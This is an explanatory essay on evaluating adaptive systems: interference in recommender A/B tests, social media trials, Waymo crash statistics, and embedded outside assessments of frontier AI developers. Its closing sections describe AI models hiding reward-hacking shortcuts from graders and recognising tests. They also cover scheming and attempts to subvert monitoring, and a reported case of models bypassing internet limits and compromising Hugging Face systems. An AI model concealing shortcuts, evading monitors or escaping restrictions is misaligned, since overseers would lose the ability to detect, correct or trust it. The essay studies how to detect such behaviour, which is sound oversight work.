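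Another remedy is to change how the algorithms are trained. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) proposes estimating, for each record, the probability that it came from each group, and weighting the records accordingly. Each algorithm then learns mostly from data it could have collected itself. Brennan and colleagues doubt that companies can easily estimate those probabilities.

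Only the company can apply most of these remedies, because outsiders do not control what a platform learns from. Outside experiments, such as those with browser extensions, also involve too few people to noticeably affect a platform's training data. This keeps the control group almost uncontaminated but does not solve the problem. In the video example, if only a few hundred people received the new policy, they would watch for 38 minutes and everyone else for 40. The test would again show a loss of 2 minutes, because so few people could not generate the discoveries that make the policy worthwhile.

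### Studying people and algorithms together

J. Nathan Matias, founder of the Citizens and Technology Lab, now at Cornell University, argues that researchers should treat people and adaptive algorithms as one system. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes a predictive policing list in Chicago that gave priority to people who already had more contact with the police. Officers followed the list, recorded more contacts with the same people and fed those records back into it. An audit that checked only the list's accuracy could miss this feedback loop, because the police were helping to create the data that appeared to confirm the list.

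Changing the algorithm alone can fail because people adapt to the change. In 2012, Instagram restricted searches for content that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. According to Matias and Wright, the people promoting this content adapted and gained popularity. The restriction would have passed a technical test, since the blocked searches returned nothing.

In *Humans and algorithms work together — so study them together*, Matias (2023) asks how societies can govern algorithms that keep changing in response to behaviour, and calls for a new science of how people and algorithms behave collectively. One way to start is to change what people do and measure how the algorithm responds. A 2023 field experiment listed in Matias's *Research Publications* encouraged people to fact-check articles, with the aim of reducing how much unreliable news recommendation algorithms spread. An outsider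 can run such a study without access to the algorithm, because the treatment is a message to people.

The case for studying the loop is strong, but its examples are weaker evidence of cause and effect. The Instagram example compares the platform before and after the change, so it does not establish what would have happened without the change. Matias and Wright also go too far when they write that adaptive algorithms "cannot be tested for bias". An evaluator can measure whether a feed shows fewer job advertisements to women this week, though the result may not hold next month, and the evaluator cannot tell from it whether the algorithm or its users started the pattern.

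### Why trials can understate the effects of social media

Bak-Coleman and colleagues, whose objection about friends on different feeds applied to the Meta experiments, also argue more broadly against treating randomised trials as conclusive. They expect trials on individuals to understate social media's effects on society, for several reasons besides interference.

Some effects spread from person to person. In one Facebook experiment, a message that let users announce they had voted produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes.

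Removing a cause may not undo its effects, which is called hysteresis. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would remain nearly as fluent, but this wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same asymmetry in the X experiment, where switching the algorithm on changed opinions but switching it off did not. Many trials test only the effect of removing something, partly because so few people have never used social media.

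Short trials can show the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look beneficial. The effects of a feed that adapts to its user may take months to settle.

These arguments justify caution about small or null results, but they do not show that the true effects are large. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that trials can also overstate effects, and that society can dampen a change as well as amplify it. The video example shows that interference can reverse a result instead of shrinking it. Hysteresis also affects observational research, so the weaknesses of trials do not make correlations more reliable.

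They recommend combining methods and trusting a finding more when methods with different assumptions give the same result. The Twitter comparison shows why the assumptions need to differ. Four methods found that personalisation reduced the time people spent on Twitter, and all four were wrong because they relied on the same assumption, that no important characteristic was missing.

### Larger groups, longer trials and repeated measurement

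Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who previously knew of no social media experiment that randomised whole groups, now cite one that used Reddit's division into communities. The main cost of this design is precision, because members of a community resemble one another. With m people in each group and a correlation of ρ between members' outcomes, n participants are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If 10,000 people belong to 100 groups of 100 and ρ is 0.05, they are worth about 1,700. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then take about 104,000 people in each arm instead of 17,000. But if treating whole communities raised the effect to 0.15, about 4,200 would be enough. Group assignment can therefore be the cheaper design if effects really do spread.

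When researchers assign friends to the same group, the feed still learns from all the groups' data together. If two communities have no members in common but watch the same videos, what the recommender learns from one will affect what it shows the other. To limit interference through both friendships and shared data, researchers need groups that differ in their tastes as well as their friendships, or a company willing to train separate models.

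Longer trials give habits, networks and algorithms time to adjust. They also lose more participants, as the months-long browser-extension study did, and the company is more likely to change the product during the trial. If a long trial surveys participants only at the end, researchers cannot tell whether an effect grew steadily or peaked early and faded.

Researchers can survey the same people every few weeks and keep collecting data after the treatment ends to see whether its effects persist. They can also run an N-of-one trial, which switches the same person between two versions of a system several times in random order. Matias has proposed using these trials to test concerns about technology. They work for outcomes that respond and recover quickly, such as last night's sleep, but work badly for political opinions, because the effect of one version may last into the period meant to test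 the other.

Some questions can be answered without these larger designs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that an ordinary trial in which people give up social media can help someone decide whether to take a break, since the people around them would keep using it. A government could not use the same trial to predict what would happen if all of a country's teenagers stopped together.

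## Crash records of driverless cars

Crash records are another kind of observational data. Nobody assigns driverless cars and human drivers to streets at random, so researchers have to adjust the two sets of records to make them comparable. Since 2021, the US regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order, mainly so that it can find defects and order recalls. Records of human drivers come mostly from the police. For most of this period, companies had to report even contacts so slight that two human drivers would have driven away, so a simple comparison of crashes per mile makes driverless cars look worse than they are.

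### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, tried to correct for this in the study that found Waymo's cars crash 68% less often than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with 1,692 company reports of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024.

Companies often filed several updates about one crash, and General Motors filed a second copy of every report from Cruise, the driverless-taxi company it owned. Removing these duplicates left the researchers with 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also excluded two that had no usable description, which left 736.

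The researchers read the companies' written description of each of the 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known name on its side. The answer was always yes if an airbag had gone off, and usually no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They kept the "yes" and "maybe" incidents, a total of 159 crashes (22%). Waymo's cars had 89 of these crashes, 64 of them with no human driver in the car.

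For human drivers, the researchers used police records from the same urban areas in Arizona, California and Texas, and federal estimates of the miles people drove there. They excluded freeways from these figures because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years.

### The crash rate and its margin of error

Waymo's cars drove 49.957 million miles without a human driver, so their crash rate was

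64 / 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles.

Human drivers had 901,525 crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Both rates count every vehicle in a crash, whoever caused it.

Allowing for chance, the exact 95% Poisson interval for the count of 64 crashes runs from 49.3 to 81.7. The lower end is the average at which 64 or more crashes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the average at which 64 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by the miles gives a range of 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million. The human rate comes from so many crashes that chance hardly affects it, so the reduction is between 60% and 76%. This range does not allow for mistakes in deciding which crashes to count.

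The evidence is weaker for particular kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 14 injury crashes, 81% fewer per mile than human drivers. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the back of the other vehicle twice, 91% below the human rate. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, 40% below the rate for human drivers, but the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymo's cars had three crashes involving cyclists, so few that their true rate could be anywhere from about 60% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. No Waymo crash in the study was fatal, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so this is very little evidence of a lower fatality rate.

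Some of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people at risk rather than from better driving, since the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Fewer injuries per mile still benefit society, though Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel this benefit if they add traffic.

### Why the cities differ

The reduction varied from city to city. The intervals in this table use the same Poisson method.

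| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result is based on two crashes, so it is compatible with Waymo's cars being much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. The IIHS press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives the Austin difference as 4% because it rounds differently.

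Adjusting for where the miles were driven changes the overall comparison little. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, while the human total includes far more driving in Los Angeles. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 67% lower than the human one.

The reduction in San Francisco is only half as large as those in Phoenix and Los Angeles. One likely reason is that fewer minor crashes between human drivers reach the police records there. About 53% of the human crashes on record in San Francisco caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, where the legal threshold for reporting damage was $300 rather than San Francisco's $1,000. If the records omit many minor crashes, they understate both the human crash rate and Waymo's advantage. For injury crashes alone,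 Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and about 81% lower in Phoenix. The San Francisco figure comes from only five crashes, but it suggests that differences in records explain more of the gap between the cities than differences in driving do.

### How much depends on the reporting threshold

The decision about which crashes a person would report matters more than any other step in the IIHS study. After the exclusions, the researchers had 372 reports about driverless Waymo cars. Readers can use the published counts to recalculate the result under looser and stricter rules.

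| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Jang's insurance-pricing study used Waymo crashes from the same federal database without this filter. Its data give a rate of 5.6 crashes per million miles, more than four times the IIHS rate.

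At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 203 crashes. Their count would reach that number only if Teoh and colleagues had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they rejected, or 45%. As a check, the team looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of "yes" cases, 42% of "maybe" cases and 16% of "no" cases. If 16% of the rejected Waymo crashes belonged in the count, the rate would be about 2.3 per million, still 44% below the human rate.

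The crash descriptions are a weak point because the companies wrote them. Nearly all had some words blacked out, and a few were blacked out completely. Companies can also leave out details. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise after the company failed to fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

Counting crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed requires little judgement, because companies must report them and they are easy to identify in police records. Waymo reports 0.29 such crashes per million miles, against 1.61 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Limiting the count to these crashes leaves fewer to study, but this matters less as the mileage grows.

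Insurance claims are another check, because they do not depend on whether anyone called the police. According to Jang, a 2024 analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles found nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer. Waymo published the analysis, so it is not independent, and two injury claims are a very small sample.

### Professional drivers as the benchmark

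The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues consider this average a legitimate benchmark because it reflects how people actually drive, but they warn that beating it does not make a driverless car "safe". A city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace taxis may care more about how robotaxis compare with taxi drivers.

In *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* (July 2026), the advocacy group Open Plans and a Hunter College research programme led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York traffic commissioner, compared Waymo's national crash record with that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Waymo's cars had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile, but their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was one and a half times that of the for-hire drivers. Open Plans' accompanying press release, *Robotaxis in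 New York City Could Spike Congestion*, described the for-hire drivers as 14 times safer than the city's average driver.

Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that Waymo questioned the definition of a serious injury and that its spokesperson cautioned against using the company's record in some cities to predict its safety in another.

The researchers retracted the safety analysis within weeks, citing discrepancies in the city's data and in its definitions of serious crashes. In their revised version, Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet and 87% fewer crashes with a death or serious injury (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*).

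An opinion article in City Journal, which strongly favours robotaxis, explains how mismatched definitions could have produced the original result. For all of New York's vehicles, the researchers defined serious injury broadly, including fractures and concussions. For the for-hire fleet, they used the city taxi regulator's category, which covers only injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability. Citywide, there were 3,188 serious or fatal crashes, 252 of them fatal, a ratio of about 13 to 1. The for-hire fleet apparently had 16 serious or fatal crashes, 15 of them fatal, which would mean that its drivers almost never seriously injured anyone without killing someone.

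If the for-hire fleet had the same ratio as the rest of the city, it would have had about 190 serious or fatal crashes in 1.75 billion miles, or 0.11 per million. Waymo's three crashes in 220 million miles come to 0.014 per million, which is 87% lower. This rough correction gives the same reduction as the revised report.

The original conclusion was weak even without the error in definitions. If both fleets had the same true rate of serious crashes, and had 19 between them, Waymo would have had three or more about 36% of the time. The researchers' confidence intervals overlapped heavily, and they acknowledged that the two rates might be comparable. They still wrote that Waymo's cars had a "significantly higher rate" (quoted in Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*).

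Miller describes one of the three crashes. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit the line of stopped cars. The crash killed someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. Without that crash, Waymo's rate would have equalled the for-hire rate even under the mismatched definitions. The researchers were right to include it, though, because police records also count human drivers who did nothing wrong, and excluding blameless crashes only for Waymo would bias the comparison in its favour.

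The New York report shows that an analysis can be independent of a company and still be flawed. Waymo had an interest in attacking the report, but its objection about the definitions was correct. The revised findings are much more favourable to Waymo, although they still compare a fleet that drove in New York with one that drove elsewhere. Comparing robotaxis with professional drivers is still reasonable, and Open Plans still wants companies to provide that comparison before they receive a licence.

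### Waymo's figures and the choice of roads

Waymo calculated that, through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The 82% is almost identical to the 81% from IIHS, but the two figures are based on very different crash rates.

| Comparison | Waymo miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Benchmark rate | Reduction |
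|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, average drivers | 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, average drivers | 271 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| New York, for-hire drivers (original) | 220 million | 0.71 | 2.15 | 67% |
| New York, for-hire drivers (revised) | – | – | – | 62% |

Waymo counts more of its own crashes than IIHS did because it includes every reported injury, even if nobody would have called the police. It also uses a higher crash rate for human drivers, partly because it adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction 74%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place, so a national estimate may not suit every city.

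The second reason is location. IIHS used crash rates for whole urban areas, and its San Francisco area included Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars hardly drove. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This raises the human crash rate because busy streets tend to have more crashes per mile. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the adjustment for unreported crashes, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's method matches the location of the driving more closely, but it relies on a statistical model that the company chose. The IIHS figures are simpler and easier for others to reproduce.

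The comparison also depends on which types of road are included. Freeways accounted for 22% of the human crashes that IIHS found before it excluded them. If freeways also carried 40% of the miles (an invented share), including them would have lowered the human rate from 4.06 to about 3.1 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 59%. Even without freeways, the crashes happened on different kinds of road, with nearly half of Waymo's occurring where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, IIHS could not tell how much this affected the result.

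The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues published in 2025, addresses these problems. To meet it, researchers must use matching definitions of a crash and of the miles driven, and account for geography, road type and operating conditions. The original New York report failed the first requirement because it used two definitions of serious injury. Waymo says its method follows the checklist, and IIHS cites it to explain why the "maybe" cases belong in the count.

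The checklist makes the choices easier to inspect but still allows different answers, as the two very different human benchmarks show. It is also not a fully independent standard for judging Waymo, because its authors include Waymo's senior director of safety science, Trent Victor, as well as Teoh and Kidd of IIHS. Waymo's website lists IIHS's chief research officer among its "safety research partners" and quotes him praising the company's openness. These ties do not show that IIHS favoured Waymo, but they are a reason for other teams to repeat the analysis, which they can do because the crash reports and Waymo's mileage are public.

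### Miles that companies do not report

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because the company voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that does so, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*.

Cruise's cars had 32 police-reportable crashes in San Francisco without a human driver at the wheel. Their crash rate would have been 6.4 per million miles if they had driven a hypothetical 5 million miles there, but 1.6 if they had driven 20 million, compared with a human rate of 2.40. Nobody can tell from the crash reports which mileage is closer to the truth. The published evidence is also unrepresentative because disclosure is voluntary, and a company with a poor safety record has little reason to publish the mileage that would reveal it.

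Even Waymo's mileage is the company's own figure, but only a very large error would overturn the main result. Waymo's cars would have matched the human crash rate only if they had actually driven about 16 million miles, less than a third of the reported distance.

Without mileage data, researchers can still study the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. This shows how their crashes differ but not which group crashes more often. In the IIHS data, another vehicle hit the car from behind in 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars still had fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. They made up a larger share because Waymo's rates for other kinds of crash were even further below the human rates. The larger share alone therefore does not show that Waymo's cars brake in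 ways that cause such collisions.

Lin and colleagues see a general problem with treating data that companies collect to comply with a rule as if it were designed to compare safety. Their argument also applies to California's "disengagement" reports, which record how often a system or its test driver ended automated driving. A company that tests on quiet streets will have fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown, even if its software is worse. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles never intended the reports to rank companies.

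Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators first state the claim they want to test, then specify the outcome, miles, driving conditions and comparison group that the claim requires. They note that the operator has the best information about its cars but also the strongest interest in the result. Excluding the operator would often make a good comparison impossible, so they recommend open methods and independent replication. They did not test this proposal on data, but the New York retraction is a clear example of the kind of error it could prevent.

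Better reporting rules would help too. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for company reports closer to the one for police reports, which should remove many trivial incidents. Teoh and colleagues also want one main record for each crash, standard injury categories, and compulsory monthly reporting of mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. They consider their own method unsustainable because three people cannot keep reading every report as fleets grow.

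### Why the records cannot isolate reinforcement learning

The crash comparisons measure Waymo's whole service. Its safety may depend on how the driving model was trained, the sensors, the separate layer that checks each planned path, the staff who assist cars remotely and which streets the company chooses. A simple rule such as obeying the speed limit could account for part of the difference from human drivers.

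The IIHS data, which cover 2021 to 2024, also predate Waymo's December 2025 account of how it trains its driving model with RL. That account does not show which cars in the study ran software trained this way, so the 68% reduction is not an estimate of what RL contributed.

Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but this does not establish that RL made the cars safer. A fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in ten even if the cars' safety had not changed, and the mix of cities also shifted between the two years. To isolate the effect of RL, Waymo would have to run two versions of its software that differed only in their RL training, assign them at random to cars on the same routes, and record which version was driving in each crash.

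## Assessments made inside the company

Only Waymo could run the comparison needed to isolate the effect of RL on its cars, because outsiders don't have the software or training records. Some developers of language models have begun to show outsiders this kind of material. In an embedded assessment, evaluators from another organisation get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that, unlike tests through an interface, these assessments can cover risks in the live systems where a developer uses its models.

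### What a test of the finished model leaves out

RL can teach a model habits that a later test does not reveal. Suppose a coding model learns during training that hiding shortcuts from its grader earns more reward. Engineers notice some cases and penalise them, and the finished model then passes a test for hidden shortcuts. Passing alone does not show whether the model has improved or only learned to avoid detection, a question METR raises. The model may also have recognised the test, a possibility Apollo Research (2026) gives as a reason for deeper access. With the training records, an evaluator could check how often hidden shortcuts earned reward, and whether the model stopped using all shortcuts or only the kinds the engineers could catch.

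Tests through an interface also miss problems in how a company uses its own models. Developers use their most capable models for research and software work, with permissions and monitoring that outsiders do not see. An evaluator who runs the model elsewhere cannot test whether the company's restrictions would hold or whether its monitoring would detect misbehaviour. In 2026, OpenAI models bypassed limits on internet access during internal testing and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

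Internal records can also reveal behaviour too rare to appear in a test. If a model tries to escape its restrictions once in 100,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no attempt. A company whose agents complete ten million tasks would have about 100 attempts in its logs, though it would still need to search the logs to find them.

### What a training-run assessment would examine

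Apollo Research, which studied o3's checkpoints with OpenAI, argues in *We need 3rd party training run assessments* that outsiders should assess whole training runs. A developer may have good evidence that a run did not produce a scheming model (one that secretly works against its developers' intentions), but publishing that evidence could reveal how it trains its models. An outsider could review the internal material and report only the conclusion.

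Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders can, but argues that detecting scheming takes additional skills, which one group could develop and apply at several companies. That would work only if such assessments became normal practice among developers.

Apollo is now trying out much of this at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside the company for four months. It will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors. The team will assess four claims:

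- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

For the first stage, OpenAI has promised selected checkpoints, training data and test results, records of changes made during training, and alerts from its monitoring systems, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

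The third claim depends heavily on how well the monitoring works. If agents complete n independent tasks without triggering a genuine alert, and the monitors would catch a share d of all attempts, the 95% upper limit on the rate of attempts is about

3 / (n × d).

If a million tasks produce no alert, the upper limit on the rate of attempted misbehaviour is 3 attempts per million tasks when the monitors catch every attempt, but 30 per million when they catch only one in ten. An assessor can estimate the fraction caught, d, by staging misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors flag. The estimate will be too high if a real model hides its attempts better than the assessor does.

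### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR reports that the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities. A test this limited could not establish how many remained.

The second engagement followed the Hugging Face incident. Staff from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August to investigate what the company's agents had done. As Charnock and colleagues explain, the investigators could study records of the model's behaviour but could not query the model itself, so they could not put it back in a similar situation, change one detail and see whether it acted differently. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, which limited how well they could check the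 record for omissions. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues consider both engagements valuable but too brief and narrow to serve as a template. They recommend continuous assessments that cover at least the monitoring and restriction of internal agents and the alignment of the models. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and would publish a detailed report at least every three months.

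### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive this access.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, but Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories.

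Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because it could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing and training. It wants evaluators to see this material and give the public reasoned conclusions about the risks.

On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work took about 28 person-weeks, compared with three in March.

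METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On the company's index of benchmark performance, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

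Readers can check little of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this report, not just information in categories defined in advance. It said it withheld confidential details that could help its competitors progress faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed material and explain whether its findings depended on that material. But METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

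The access did let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, which nobody could have known without access to the private document.

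An assessment can be published without heavy redaction. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies withheld further information that was important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains part of the difference, because an estimate of how fast a company is improving its models has to draw on the information its competitors would most like to have.

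### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. That month the company published principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

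| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will work with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring alerts |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records from that run |
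| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models, to monitor training runs and find faults in them | Goodfire's own analysis software |

METR's part is the most direct outside examination of RL so far. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within that one run. Mowshowitz also quotes a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

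Transluce, a non-profit research group, has published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will have six weeks of access from early December. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and equipment. OpenAI decides whether to grant any access beyond the agreement, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether it got it. The two organisations intend to follow this pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

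Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee if OpenAI's managers do not resolve them.

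Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on testing, internal use and whether monitoring would detect subversion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

These terms give the assessors more freedom than METR had in June, when METR needed OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

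### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, gives a standard for judging these arrangements. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, so the letter partly reflects the interests of organisations that want access. The table compares its five conditions with the two companies' arrangements.

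| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, control their reports and do no other significant business with the company | Largely met. METR takes no payment, though it used free computing | Largely met for Transluce, doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several organisations with different expertise cover a range of risks | Partly met. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture | Partly met. There are four organisations, but all work on alignment and safeguards |
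| Evaluators can publish methods, findings and terms, and can speak freely to the board | Partly met. Anthropic cannot veto findings but decides what is sensitive | Partly met. Transluce can reach a board committee but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| The company cannot retaliate over unwelcome findings | Weak. Anthropic can withdraw access | Weak. Transluce's published terms include an appeal process but no explicit protection |
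| Access matches that of senior staff who do comparable work | Closest to being met | Not met |

Redaction is the hardest condition to assess. The Forum would allow it only for a limited time, and only to protect critical intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's aim of not helping its competitors could count as protecting intellectual property, or even public safety if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. But when a company decides what qualifies, outsiders have to trust that it applied the rule fairly. Charnock and colleagues propose a narrower right to redact, with evaluators indicating whether each redaction matters to the conclusions. Having evaluators do this is the best available safeguard when the evidence itself has to stay secret, and METR already does something similar.

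Independence is also a matter of degree. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Anthropic's work with the consulting firm Accenture also raises a question about independence. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published by Anthropic, says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. A commitment of that size is hard to reconcile with the Forum's rule against other significant business.

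### Whether access produces evidence

Some critics doubt that access will produce useful results, an objection stated in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has given more specific reasons, EconoTimes reported. Evaluators need expertise in the systems they examine, and results are hard to compare if everyone uses different methods. Others may be unable to reproduce a test without the model's weights.

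An embedded assessment is hard to reproduce, almost by design. Anyone can repeat KataGo's defeats, and other researchers can count Waymo's crashes again, but only people whom Anthropic admits can repeat METR's analysis of Anthropic's internal data. One remedy, which the Forum's second condition encourages, is for two organisations to assess the same question separately and publish where they disagree. OpenAI has mostly given its assessors different questions, so their reports will do little to check one another.

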